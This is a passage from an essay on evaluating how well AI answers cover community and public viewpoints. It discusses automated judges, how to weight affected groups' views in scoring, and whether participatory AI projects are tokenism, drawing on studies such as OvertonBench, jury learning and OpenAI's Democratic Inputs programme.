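Only about three to five people from each country rated each comment, but their explanations support the differences. Indian participants saw the first comment as encouraging. They thought the second could make someone fear that their partner stayed out of pity, while American participants found it rude to anyone, disabled or not.

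A small average gap between a community and the public is a poor reason to leave the community out of an evaluation. An evaluator should look at each viewpoint separately and choose raters because they hold it. Telling a model which group to consider may not help much. In Phutane and Vashistha's study, adding India to the prompt did not significantly change most models' scores, and the US-made models still gave much higher ableism ratings than disabled Indians did.

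### OvertonBench's automated judge

OvertonBench's automated judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, predicts how a participant would rate a model's answer. For the benchmark's 15 political questions, it received the participant's written view and their ratings of seven other models' answers. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Averaging the participant's seven other ratings gave an error of 0.70, so the judge was only slightly more accurate.

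Poole-Dayan and colleagues replaced the human ratings of one model at a time with the judge's predictions and kept people's ratings of the other seven. Across the eight tests, they report an average rank correlation of 0.88 between the resulting order of the models and the order under human ratings alone. This shows only that the judge can often place one new model among others that people have already rated.

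The paper also lists the judge's predicted scores for all eight models. Ranking the models by these scores gives a correlation of only 0.26 with the human ranking. The judge's largest error was ranking Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while people ranked it seventh. Without that model, the correlation rises to 0.68. Some disagreement is unsurprising because people's scores for most of the models were too close to separate reliably. Even so, a developer who relied on the judge to pick the best model would have chosen one that people rated near the bottom.

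The researchers found no significant difference in the judge's accuracy by sex or ethnicity, and a very small one by political party. They did not check disability or migration status. The checks compared the size of the errors, not their direction. A judge could be equally accurate for two groups but consistently overestimate how well one of them feels represented, which would inflate that group's coverage.

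An evaluator using this judge still has to recruit people from the community, because the judge predicts people's views from their own ratings. But it could reduce the work of testing later models, since people who have rated seven answers wouldn't have to read the eighth.

### Five communities rate AI stories

More recent models were still unreliable as judges for some communities. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) had 19 people from five African communities rate 199 illustrated AI stories about living with diabetes. The communities were Hausa in Nigeria, Kikuyu and Luo in Kenya, AmaXhosa in South Africa and Xichangana in Mozambique. Each person scored about 40 stories from 0 to 100 for how well the stories fitted life in their own community.

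The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is high when raters give similar scores to the same story and different scores to different stories. It was 0.81 for the Hausa raters, between 0.60 and 0.63 for the Luo, AmaXhosa and Kikuyu raters, and only 0.33 for the Xichangana raters.

The Xichangana raters agreed that the stories were bad but not on which were worst, which makes their figure of 0.33 less alarming. They gave nearly all the stories low scores, averaging 24.5. When every story scores between about 20 and 30, a five-point disagreement is enough to change their order. An evaluator who saw only the 0.33 might have discarded the scores as noise.

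After the individual ratings, each community met for three discussions of about two hours. The second focused on stories that had divided the raters. People explained norms they had taken for granted and discovered that they gave different weight to the same feature or disagreed about what was normal. Some noticed details they had missed. The raters could then revise or keep their interpretations.

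A Xichangana participant, for instance, pointed out that wearing a hat to a medical consultation is disrespectful. A rater who overlooked the hat, or cared less about it, could reasonably have scored the story higher. Averaging the two scores would hide the reason for the difference. When raters score viewpoint coverage, a discussion like this could show whether two of them hold different views or one missed a sentence in the answer.

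Five AI judges, including GPT-5.5, scored the same stories. Their scores correlated with the community's average scores at 0.82 to 0.89 for Luo stories, but only 0.26 to 0.40 for AmaXhosa ones. The Luo and AmaXhosa raters agreed among themselves to a similar extent, so human disagreement doesn't explain the difference. The judges' scores were 35 to 45 points too high for Xichangana, while those from GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 were about 15 points too low for Kikuyu.

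An error as large as the one for Xichangana would make group coverage meaningless. On a 1-to-5 scale, that error is 1.4 to 1.8 points. Adding it to every mean in the asylum example would raise coverage from 3/6 to 5/6 or 6/6 and hide the failure on tied permits.

The judges had general instructions but no examples of how each community had scored stories, so calibration might improve them. Automated scores also differed from people's in Samiksha. Before using a judge, an evaluator should have members of each community rate a sample of answers, then check whether the judge ranks them in the same order and gives similar scores. Subtracting 40 points from a judge's Xichangana scores would correct the average, but the judge would still be poor at telling better stories from worse ones. The evaluator should repeat the check whenever the judge changes, since Gemini went from too lenient to too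 harsh on ableism between versions.

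## Combining affected people's views with population opinion

When an evaluator scores answers against both the public's viewpoints and an affected community's, different answers sometimes score highest on each. Suppose the question is whether doctors should be able to hold psychiatric patients in hospital against their will. One answer covers most of the public's views but few of former patients' views, and another does the reverse. To say which is better overall, the evaluator has to decide how much former patients' views should count. Political philosophers similarly disagree about how much the votes of affected people should count.

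### Equal votes or votes in proportion to stakes

The case for giving everyone's view equal weight is that everyone's life matters equally. *Equality of power and fair public decision making* notes that many political theorists treat equal weight for each person's opinion as the defining feature of democracy. Equal weighting also means nobody has to judge whose stake is larger. A patient can lose their freedom, a father may fear that his daughter will kill herself if doctors release her, and a nurse may fear assault. Whoever ranked these stakes would have a lot of power over the result.

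Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, argue that power should be proportional to people's stakes, meaning how much a decision affects their interests, not how strongly they feel about it. They accept equal votes in general elections, where stakes are roughly comparable. When stakes are very unequal, they consider equal votes disrespectful, because the people with the most to lose have to submit to people the decision hardly affects.

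Suppose 100 people vote on a new power to detain patients. Ninety-six would feel slightly safer and gain one unit of wellbeing each, while four would lose 30 units each. The proposal passes by 96 to 4 if votes count equally, but fails by 120 to 96 if they are weighted in proportion to each person's stake. Weighting votes this way is the same as adding up gains and losses, so the option with the greater total benefit always wins. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a version of this result that gives priority to people who are worse off. It assumes that people vote in their own interests and that someone can measure their stakes.

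*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) defends weighted votes because they give people more control over their own lives. In its example, three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to a different person, who wants it, and very little to the other two, who vote against it. Each person loses the vote that matters most to them if votes are equal, but wins it if votes are weighted.

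Angell and Huseby also discuss a compromise by Goodin and Tanasoca, in which everyone gets the same total voting power and divides it among the decisions that affect them. A former patient could use most of theirs on mental health law but would have little left for housing or tax. Goodin and Tanasoca object that votes in proportion to stakes would give more power to people with more property. Angell and Huseby reply that a billionaire's investment may matter less than a site that poor people need for their way of life, but they concede that some rich people would sometimes have more influence.

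The argument from stakes is strongest when a small group bears nearly all the burden, as with detention. But it is an argument about who should decide. A reader who wants to know what the public thinks needs to know what share of people hold each view, whatever their stake. We also can't infer people's opinions from their stakes, since some former patients are glad that a doctor detained them.

### Representing discourses instead of people

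Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008), in *Discursive Representation*, propose representing discourses, which are shared ways of making sense of an issue. In criminal justice, for example, one discourse treats crime as a rational choice and favours deterrence, while another blames social conditions and favours social policy. A small "Chamber of Discourses" would include representatives of every relevant discourse, regardless of how many people subscribe to it.

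They reason that policies improve when they face criticism from every direction, and that a criticism may be correct even if few people make it. A debate may even benefit from a view that nobody holds, which is presumably why the Catholic Church appointed a devil's advocate to argue against proposed saints. Giving out seats in proportion to support can also backfire, because a lopsided group is likely to polarise.

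Dryzek and Niemeyer also point out that one person can hold several discourses. A government employee may prefer a party on moral grounds but vote against it for fear of losing their job, so their vote reflects only the fear. Similarly, a former patient may think that detention saved their life and that it was cruel. A list of viewpoints can include both views.

To find the discourses, researchers can ask several hundred people to rank 35 to 60 statements by how much they agree with them, then use a statistical technique called factor analysis to find a few common patterns in the rankings. Dryzek and Niemeyer recommend this method or in-depth interviews when researchers know little about the range of opinion, because a survey will miss any discourse its designer didn't think of.

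Unweighted coverage is close to this proposal, since it counts each viewpoint once regardless of its popularity, and it has some of the same problems. A discourse about a group can be prominent while the group itself is absent. Dryzek and Niemeyer give the example of the singer Bono, whose discourse about Africa may be "only weakly present in Africa itself". The number of discourses also depends on who divides them up. They cite a study of American environmental politics that lists seven environmental discourses and one anti-environmental one. An answer that gave all eight equal space would give environmentalists seven eighths of it.

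### Why the conflict returns in the answer

Supporters of all three positions can accept the same list of viewpoints, because adding a former patient's view doesn't remove anyone else's. Agreeing on an answer is harder, because one view has to come first and every view takes up space.

In the invented example below, former patients make up 4% of the population, and each person holds one viewpoint. The labels show whether a viewpoint came from the general sample (p), former patients (a) or both (s).

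| Label | Should doctors be able to detain psychiatric patients? | Population | Former patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | Yes, to protect the public | 40% | 0% |
| p2 | Yes, because doctors know what an ill person needs | 25% | 0% |
| s1 | Only if the patient's life is in danger | 15% | 15% |
| s2 | Only if a court reviews the case within days | 10% | 15% |
| s3 | No, because the patient has committed no crime | 8% | 20% |
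| a1 | No, because fear of detention stops people asking for help | 1% | 25% |
| a2 | Only on terms the patient agreed to while well | 0.5% | 12.5% |
| a3 | Yes, but in a small crisis house, because wards are frightening | 0.5% | 12.5% |

If a 300-word answer divides its space equally, each viewpoint gets about 37 words, and a reader may conclude that a2 is as common as p1. If it divides the space by prevalence, p1 gets 120 words and a1 gets three. Repeating a view could also mislead readers, because Dryzek and Niemeyer cite an experiment in which a message's influence depended more on how often people repeated it than on how many people presented it.

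Adding one group's perspective to an answer may also lower another group's approval, and long answers are harder to read, as Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers on 20 issues, including abortion and gun control. Answers with one short paragraph for each side averaged less than 10% lower approval than answers that argued only the rater's side. Approval from the two sides differed by less than 5% on average. Including an opposing view therefore lowered approval only slightly, although the drop might be larger for an answer with eight viewpoints.

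Stray and colleagues propose their own rule for choosing an answer. They first set aside any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. From the rest, they choose the one that both sides approve of most equally. An evaluator could apply this rule to former patients and everyone else, but people may approve of an answer that leaves out an important viewpoint. Most members of the public wouldn't notice that a1 was missing, because they have never heard of it.

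The wording of the rating question also matters. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) changed the instructions for an automated judge so that an answer could earn credit for including a person's view among others. The original instructions focused on whether the answer represented that one person.

### Five ways to combine the scores

Suppose answer A covers two viewpoints raised only by the general population and two that affected people share. Answer B covers the same two shared viewpoints and two raised only by affected people. An evaluator could report coverage of each group's viewpoints separately, merge the two lists of viewpoints, weight each viewpoint by its prevalence, give affected people extra weight, or require a minimum score for every group.

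| Score | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Public coverage | 4/5 = 0.80 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Group coverage | 2/6 = 0.33 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Merged coverage | 4/8 = 0.50 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| Weighted by prevalence | 0.90 | 0.265 |
| Weighted, counting each former patient ten times | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Lower of public and group coverage | 0.33 | 0.40 |

With these figures, an evaluator could truthfully report that A is much better, that B is better or that there is no difference.

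The merged score is a tie, even though A includes none of the viewpoints held only by former patients. The score also depends on how the evaluator divides the viewpoints. Wu and Bodhwani warn that in systems that combine several components with equal weights, splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence although nobody has changed their mind. If the evaluator splits a1 into "people hide their symptoms from doctors" and "people avoid hospitals", and B mentions both, then B covers 5/9 of the merged list and A covers 4/9. Splitting p1 instead would put A ahead.

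Splitting a viewpoint doesn't change the prevalence-weighted score if the answer covers both parts, because their shares add up to the original viewpoint's share. Like the weighted score that Poole-Dayan and colleagues report for OvertonBench, this score counts every person equally. But only 2% of the population holds a1, a2 or a3, so an answer that omits all three can still score 0.98. An evaluator who reported only this score would gain almost nothing from interviewing former patients.

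In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) finds the same mistake in the use of human ratings to train language models. Coyne argues that it is self-defeating to choose raters because they experience different harms and then average their judgements.

### Jury learning and extra weight for affected people

The best-known method for giving some raters more influence comes from content moderation. Programs that flag abusive comments usually learn from the majority verdict of the people who labelled the training data. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) instead lets the person running the program choose who decides, by filling 12 jury seats according to characteristics such as gender, race and politics. The system predicts how individual labellers would rate a comment, draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median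 of those averages.

The researchers asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of these juries. The share of non-White members was 2.9 times as high in the juries as among the original labellers, and the juries reversed an average of 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions. The reversals tended to be on comments the labellers had disagreed about.

Applying the idea to the worked example shows how much weight a small group needs. Let *w* be the number of times that each former patient counts. A covers the views of 30% of former patients and B covers those of 67.5%, which gives

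$$\text{A}=\frac{0.888+0.012w}{0.96+0.04w}\qquad\qquad\text{B}=\frac{0.238+0.027w}{0.96+0.04w}$$

In each numerator, the first number is the share of the population who are not former patients and whose view the answer covers. The second is the same share for former patients, multiplied by their extra weight, *w*. B overtakes A only when *w* is above about 43. Reserving six of 12 jury seats for former patients would count each of them 24 times, and A would still win by 0.61 to 0.46. Former patients would need eight of the 12 seats for B to win.

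Gordon and colleagues suggest finding the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. Similarly, an evaluator who gives affected people extra weight could publish the value of *w* at which the ranking changes. Readers who think former patients' views should count twice or even ten times as much would then know that A still ranks higher.

Jury learning makes the choice of weights visible but doesn't make it fair. Someone could leave out the group that a comment attacks, or fill the jury with racists. A platform could also blame the jury for its own decisions. Gordon and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations publish the make-up of their juries so that others can challenge it.

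Coyne classifies jury learning as a method that gives raters authority, meaning their judgements count because of who they are. In Coyne's view, raters can have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population. A jury weighted towards former patients would fail that test, although Brighouse and Fleurbaey could reply that former patients' stakes entitle them to a greater say. An evaluator can avoid the dispute by treating former patients' views as evidence. To learn what harm detention does, it makes sense to ask a wide range of people who have been detained, whether or not they represent the population.

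Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, built a system that predicts which group a comment targets and then how members of that group would rate it, so nobody has to choose a jury. On a scale from 0 to 4, its average error in predicting the targeted group's mean rating was 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a model that had no information about the raters. However, it identified exactly the right target groups for only 58 of 100 comments.

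Fleisig and colleagues suggest using a gap between the predicted rating and the majority's as a sign that a comment needs more ratings from the targeted community or a decision by its members. They don't replace the majority's rating with the predicted one, and they warn against treating a predicted rating as the opinion of a whole group.

Later work has focused on modelling raters better. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a system that matches or beats jury learning on every dataset tested and trains about twice as fast. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters by how much they agree with one another. With either method, an evaluator still has to decide how many seats to give former patients.

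### A minimum for every group

The last rule requires every answer to reach a minimum coverage for each group. If the minimum is 0.5, A's coverage is too low for former patients and B's is too low for the public. A developer could fix this by including some of each group's views, but covering the views that the groups share is easier because these count towards both scores.

Consider two more answers that cover four viewpoints each.

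| | Public coverage | Group coverage | Weighted by prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer C: p1, s1, s2, s3 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Answer D: p1, s1, s2, a1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

C and D both pass, and C has the better scores. But C covers none of the three viewpoints that only former patients supplied, while D covers one. A developer who optimised for the minimum would probably produce answers like C, so the evaluator should also report how many of the group's distinctive viewpoints each answer covers.

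### Which rule suits which claim

Wu and Bodhwani argue that an evaluator should state whether a score estimates what people think or deliberately changes the weight given to different groups' views, for example to help a neglected minority. Both kinds of score can be reasonable, but they support different claims.

| Claim about an answer | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| It represents the views of most people | Weight by prevalence, using a random sample |
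| It includes the range of known views | Merged coverage, with the full list published |
| It represents former patients' views | Group coverage, plus the count of distinctive viewpoints |
| It leaves no group badly represented | A minimum for every group, set in advance |
| It gives proper weight to those with most at stake | Extra weight, with the reason and the reversal point published |

Reporting public and group coverage as separate scores is the best default. A developer can see from answer A's public coverage of 0.80 and group coverage of 0.33 that it needs more of what former patients think, but couldn't see this from a merged score of 0.50. The evaluator should also publish which viewpoints each answer covers and how common those viewpoints are, so that anyone who prefers another scoring rule can apply it.

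### Telling readers whose view it is

Even an answer with good coverage can mislead readers about who believes what. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose an option. A model that swaps the two figures still gets the overall share right, at 50%, but is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points, an error that a check against national opinion alone would miss.

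An answer can avoid this by saying who holds each view and roughly how common it is. For the invented example, it might read:

> About two thirds of people support detention, to protect the public or because doctors know what an ill person needs. A quarter would allow it only if the patient's life is in danger, or only with a quick court review. Around one in twelve oppose it because the patient has committed no crime. Former patients are much more likely to oppose it. Their most common reason, which hardly anyone else gives, is that fear of detention stops people asking for help. Some former patients would accept it on terms they agreed to while well.

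This answer takes fewer than 100 words and mentions seven of the eight viewpoints. The people who hold them might find a single clause too short to represent them fairly, so the evaluator would need to ask them. But it gives former patients' reasons more space than their numbers alone would justify, without suggesting that these reasons are common.

A model should give figures only if it has a survey to draw on. In a random sample of 1,000 people, about five would hold a2, and its true share could be between about 0.2% and 1.2%, so "fewer than one in fifty" is safer than "0.5%". If the evaluator found former patients through a charity, the answer can say that "some former patients" hold a view, but it has no basis for saying that "a quarter of former patients" do.

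Attribution can also create a stereotype. "Former patients oppose detention" would be wrong in this example, since 55% of them would allow it in some form. The same mistake is easy to make about assisted dying. Most disabled people in British polls support it, even though many organisations that speak for them oppose it.

An answer should keep the popularity of a view separate from the evidence for it. Whether fear of detention stops people asking for help is a factual question, so readers need to know what research has found, regardless of whether 1% or 40% of people believe it does.

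## Tokenism: telling consultation from influence

Former patients might spend an afternoon recalling a frightening hospital stay to help evaluate a model. Even if the evaluator reports that the model's answers cover only a third of their viewpoints, the developer can leave the model unchanged. Critics call it tokenism to consult people without giving them influence over the outcome. Evaluation is especially open to this charge because participants shape a score that nobody has to act on.

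### Arnstein's ladder

The classic account of tokenism comes from American city planning. In the 1960s, federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods were supposed to involve their residents. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) argued that participation means power, and ranked eight kinds of involvement by how much power residents had.

| Level | Rungs, from the top | What residents get |
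|---|---|---|
| Citizen power | Citizen control, delegated power, partnership | Control, a majority of seats, or the ability to negotiate |
| Tokenism | Placation, consultation, informing | A chance to advise, to speak, or to listen |
| Non-participation | Therapy, manipulation | Officials try to "cure" or "educate" them |

Arnstein did not object to asking residents for their opinions, but called consultation a sham if it was all they got, because officials could ignore what they heard. In New Haven, Connecticut, officials held a large meeting about a funding proposal that residents had not helped to write. One official asked for a show of hands for and against a health clinic, and an observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood.

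People can also answer a survey sincerely without revealing what they most want. Poor mothers kept telling surveyors that they wanted small playgrounds. Most did not know what else was available and assumed that a modest request had the best chance. Arnstein thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. Similarly, an evaluator who asks migrants to rate five chatbot answers could never learn that the migrants would rather speak to a human official.

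Consultation did change the outcome in Denver. Planners there assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed lessons in how to spend their money. Residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and advice, and cashed welfare cheques. Residents and planners together replaced the lessons with a plan for new credit institutions. Arnstein still classed this as consultation because she ranked participation by how much power people have, not by what they achieve, and the residents could not have overruled the planners.

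Arnstein admitted that the ladder was a simplification. Real programmes might need 150 rungs, officials differ in what they want, and so do residents. OvertonBench and STELA are still easy to place on the ladder. Both are consultation, because people gave their views and researchers decided what to do with them.

### Work, consultation and justice

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* that machine learning already depends on a great deal of participation. People who label images or solve the picture puzzles on login pages improve companies' products, often without being paid or even knowing it. Sloane and colleagues call this "participation as work". "Participation as consultation" is a short project in which designers ask people for their views. "Participation as justice" is a long-term partnership that benefits both sides.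 Sloane and colleagues doubt that a company can achieve this while it profits from other people's data. They also warn against "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses the language of participation to cover up involvement that is exploitative or empty.

Getting a migrant's consent and paying them to rate two dozen answers addresses the criticism about unpaid work, but it doesn't give them any say over what happens next.

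Sloane and colleagues also object that a company may consult people while designing a product, then sell it in places where it has consulted nobody. Coverage scores can also be used in places where nobody was consulted. A list of British disabled people's views on the 2026 bill would be a poor guide to opinion in Canada, where assisted dying is already legal. A developer that advertised its British score to Canadian hospitals would be taking credit for consulting Canadians when it had not.

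Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, are more hopeful. They think participation can supply knowledge that designers lack and leave communities with new skills and contacts. But they also argue that a company's workshops can't replace elections and laws, because participants are there at the company's invitation and have no right to hold it to account, as citizens do with their government.

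Others can take the benefits of a project even when its participants have influence. More than 400 people from over 20 countries joined Masakhane, an online community working on translation for African languages. They voted on meeting agendas and produced 46 translation benchmarks, including tests of translation from English into 39 African languages. They had far more control than raters usually have, but Birhane and colleagues warn that companies with more data and computing power could use the results to build profitable products and give little back.

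In ten days in 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and labelled 300 hours of speech in their language, then refused to let companies have it. They insisted that Māori people should build any technology that used the recordings and should benefit directly from it. A community that supplies viewpoints for a benchmark needs to settle such terms beforehand, because nobody can take the viewpoints back once they are public.

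Improving a system may not help the people who took part. Birhane and colleagues give the example of computer vision that targets refugees, which harms them however well it works. Similarly, an immigration agency could use a model to catch asylum seekers in minor contradictions, even if the model's answers represented every migrant viewpoint.

### The participatory ceiling

Participants in AI projects seldom make the important decisions. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Yang and colleagues analysed 80 papers that described their approach as participatory AI and interviewed 12 of the authors. Most projects asked people about details of a system and left the key design decisions to the developers. The interviewees often wanted to give participants more power but lacked the time or money.

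Some projects used stand-ins, including algorithms, for the people affected. An automated judge that predicts disabled people's ratings is this kind of stand-in. It may save money, but it can't object to the question or withdraw, as a human participant could.

In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) argue that general-purpose models have a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how much power affected communities can have over them. They reviewed several ways outsiders contribute to such models: rating answers for training, helping to write rules, trying to make the model fail, and advising on a particular field. Most let people comment or discuss but gave them no control over decisions.

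Suresh and colleagues give two causes. First, companies control the models and have little incentive to share that control. They may not be liable for harm their models do in other firms' products, and a community partner might criticise them in public. Second, people know most about their own situations, whereas a general-purpose model is meant for every situation. A teacher can say a lot about a tutoring tool in her own classroom, but much less about whether a model should value "being respectful" above "conveying clear intentions".

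The second cause is less of a problem for viewpoint coverage because the evaluator asks a specific question, such as whether a care worker's visa should tie them to one employer. The first cause matters only after the scoring, because nobody needs a developer's permission to collect viewpoints, test a public model and publish the result. A disability organisation could therefore own a benchmark outright and still have no say over the models it tests. As Suresh and colleagues note, people who help evaluate a model have no guarantee that products built on it won't harm others in their community.

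They propose adding two layers above the general model, or "foundation". The "subfloor" serves one field, such as healthcare, and belongs mainly to bodies like charities, unions and local governments. The "surface" is a particular use of the model. In their healthcare example, patient organisations pool recordings of different accents and dialects to improve and audit a tool that transcribes medical appointments. Patients and staff at each hospital then decide whether they want the tool.

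Applying this to evaluation would put scores in front of someone who can act on them. Disability organisations could maintain a shared set of questions and viewpoints, and a hospital buying a chatbot could require minimum group coverage in its contract. The hospital has far more influence than a survey respondent because it can refuse to buy. But Suresh and colleagues give only hypothetical examples, and they warn that the layers could blur who is responsible for harm, give companies new opportunities for participation-washing, and burden people who already have little time.

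### OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) analysed OpenAI's call for proposals and the teams' reports. They also interviewed four of the teams and heard from two more by email. They identified six assumptions that most, but not all, of the projects shared.

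| Assumption | A project that did something different |
|---|---|
| Participation must work at a large scale | Common Ground held video calls for groups of three or four |
| It should concern one general model | Ubuntu-AI planned an image generator that would credit and pay African artists |
| One procedure suits everyone | Inclusive AI compared voting methods in two marginalised groups |
| The result should be a set of principles | Case Law for AI asked people to choose responses to specific situations |
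| Participants should agree | Recursive Public mapped the variety of opinions |
| Participants should mirror the population | Inclusive AI recruited disabled Americans and people from the Global South |

OpenAI's call partly explains the similarities. It required at least 500 participants and described a hypothetical system based on Pol.is, the opinion-mapping tool that OvertonBench also adapted. Measuring coverage doesn't assume that people should agree, because a list can include opposing views. OvertonBench did use one procedure for everyone and a sample that mirrored the population.

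Inclusive AI used a chatbot to moderate its discussions and found that satisfaction differed between people who had trusted AI beforehand and those who had not. Moats and Ganguly suggest that people who distrust AI may need a human moderator. An evaluator also has reason to offer one, because these people may have objections that enthusiastic participants lack.

Moats and Ganguly then ran a small, informal exercise in which teachers in Kolkata used ChatGPT to write quiz questions. The researchers expected complaints about Western examples, but the teachers didn't mind them. One teacher worried instead that students would learn to predict the quiz if teachers across the country got similar questions from the tool. An evaluator who had asked only about cultural bias would have missed this concern.

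Moats and Ganguly conclude that organisers should start with a specific community and a practical task, and ask about problems before asking for principles. Their study involved one group of teachers recruited through personal contacts, so it can't show that small exercises generally work better. They don't reject larger exercises, and suggest that people could discuss a task in small groups and then vote on which problems matter most.

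### What the developers did with the results

OpenAI described the programme as a pilot and said the results were not binding. At a civic technology conference, Marci Harris of POPVOX called exercises with nothing at stake "market research". Most of the teams that Moats and Ganguly spoke to were happy with the experience and said OpenAI had not tried to steer their work. But many thought it had little interest in the results, and some suspected it already had a plan. These are the impressions of a few people, who could not see inside the company.

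According to Moats and Ganguly, OpenAI's response to the interim reports acknowledged that people anxious about AI might be less willing to take part. It also said the aim was to give "a platform to different viewpoints", not just to side with the majority. OpenAI invited some of the teams to collaborate on its alignment research. When Moats and Ganguly published their article in May 2025, they had yet to hear a clear account of how OpenAI would use public input, and the company had not replied to their enquiry.

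In a similar project at Anthropic, about 1,000 US adults proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic acknowledged that these principles overlapped little with its own, but Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, report that it adopted only one of the public's principles in its later models. So public input can reach a product, though very little did here. Anthropic had also kept only principles with broad agreement, and Suresh and colleagues point out that this removed divisive ones, such as those on whether to put individual or collective good first. Filtering a list of viewpoints this way would remove most of what makes a question contested.

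Both projects asked the public for rules, but neither involved a developer changing a model because an affected community scored it badly. Suresh and colleagues' review mentions community research that shaped a benchmark, but gives no example of a developer acting on the scores. Such scores may still have an effect, because a company might fix a model after a poor score and never say why. But without that explanation, participants can't tell whether their scores changed anything.

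### In defence of limited consultation

People can find errors without power over the outcome. When disabled participants told Google's chatbot that a boy in a wheelchair could play basketball, they identified a mistake that any developer would presumably want to fix. Consultation is less likely to succeed when the fix is expensive or would annoy other customers. The Denver planners had no obvious reason to insist on consumer education, but a developer may have a strong reason to keep its answers short.

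Comparing models also requires some standardisation, because every model has to answer the same questions. But community members can write those questions, as they did for Samiksha.

The most practical defence is that developers will decide what their models say whether or not they consult anyone. If disabled people boycott an evaluation, chatbots will still answer questions about assisted dying, and developers will rely on their own judgement about those answers. Birhane and colleagues count refusal as a form of participation, and the Māori speakers used it effectively because they held recordings that companies couldn't easily get elsewhere. Refusal gives less leverage to a group whose opinions are already widely available online.

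This defence assumes that weak consultation does no harm. Moats and Ganguly raise the possibility that such exercises act as a smokescreen against outside regulation. If so, taking part could leave people worse off. The risk is greatest when a developer runs the consultation and advertises it. An independent evaluator who publishes bad scores gives regulators evidence of problems instead of reassuring them. On balance, limited consultation is worth doing if the organisers tell people how little power they will have.

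### Why sharing control is difficult

*Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) describes practical problems that organisers face when they want to share control. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 people from 35 countries, including activists and journalists, helped label news reports of feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. The labels marked harmful practices, such as blaming the victim, and good ones, such as giving a helpline number. The researchers hoped to explore whether AI could support better reporting.

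The project team drafted a set of labels in English, had them translated into Spanish and Portuguese, and invited participants to change them. Fifty people came to the first online workshop. Participants added a label for passive phrasing that hides the killer's responsibility, and extended the project to cover photographs as well as text. But the English example "passionate outburst" became *crimen pasional* in Spanish, a phrase long used to excuse such killings. Participants also disagreed about whether a report should give the exact location of the crime, because norms differ between countries.

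The researchers gave up on a single set of labels and held separate workshops in Spanish, with 31 people, and English, with 14. The Spanish speakers, most of them from Latin America, could settle on working definitions. Gao and colleagues call this "tactical consensus", an agreement good enough for a particular purpose that leaves the underlying disagreement unresolved. The English speakers came from countries as far apart as Nepal and Kenya and found it much harder to agree. An evaluator who convenes "migrants" as one group might have the same difficulty.

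Splitting the groups doubled the organising work, and the researchers were still considering whether they could manage a second workshop in Portuguese. Gao and colleagues say a task they could have outsourced and finished in a week might take months when participants help shape it.

Some participants also wanted less involvement than others. After the second round of workshops, 28 people chose to keep labelling articles, work that could be distressing. Gao and colleagues conclude that people should be able to choose how much they take on. A project that gives everyone a vote on everything may keep only the people with the most free time.

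The researchers kept some decisions for themselves. They considered asking participants how to set the pay, but decided the question would burden people who could hardly influence the answer, given the universities' budgets and payment rules. This may have been sensible, but organisers can use the same argument to keep control of almost any decision.

### Six tests and a worked audit

A claim to have "involved the community" is hard to check, but six narrower questions have observable answers. The table applies them to Gao and colleagues' project, which suits an audit because they documented their decisions unusually well. The project produced a labelled dataset rather than a score, but the dataset could be used to evaluate AI tools.

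| Test | What would show influence | Gao and colleagues' project |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the questions? | Participants could change the topic, wording or criteria | Researchers chose the topic and drafted the labels; participants revised the labels and supplied articles |
| Who could stop publication? | Participants had a veto, or could withdraw their contributions | No such power described |
| Which viewpoints were dropped, and why? | A published list of rejected proposals, with reasons | Reasons for abandoning a single set of labels, but no list |
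| What changed? | Dated changes to the benchmark or model, linked to what people said | Labels, articles and workshop format changed; there was no AI product to change |
| Were participants told? | Everyone who took part heard the outcome | Weekly meetings and shared notes for those who kept labelling; nothing on people who left earlier |
| Who owns the data? | A written agreement giving participants rights over its use | No agreement described |

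The dispute about crime locations shows why the third test matters. A later version of the English labels, pictured in the paper, includes the passive phrasing that participants had complained about. It also gives the exact crime location as an example of unnecessary detail about the victim, which was the view of one side in the dispute. Gao and colleagues don't explain how that side won. Someone who thought reports should include the location could not tell whether other participants had outvoted them or the researchers had never changed the draft.

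The project would belong on different rungs of Arnstein's ladder for different decisions. Participants were close to partners in deciding what counted as harmful reporting, but had no documented power over publication or ownership. Averaging the two ratings would hide both facts, so an evaluator should publish all six answers.

The fourth test is the hardest to apply, because after a consultation a developer may announce a change it had already planned. An evaluator can guard against this by asking the developer to record its plans before anyone sees the participants' views. Birhane and colleagues also caution that some benefits of participation, such as confidence and new contacts, appear slowly and are hard to measure. A project that changes no model could therefore still have been worth joining, but only the participants can say whether it was, so the evaluator should ask them.

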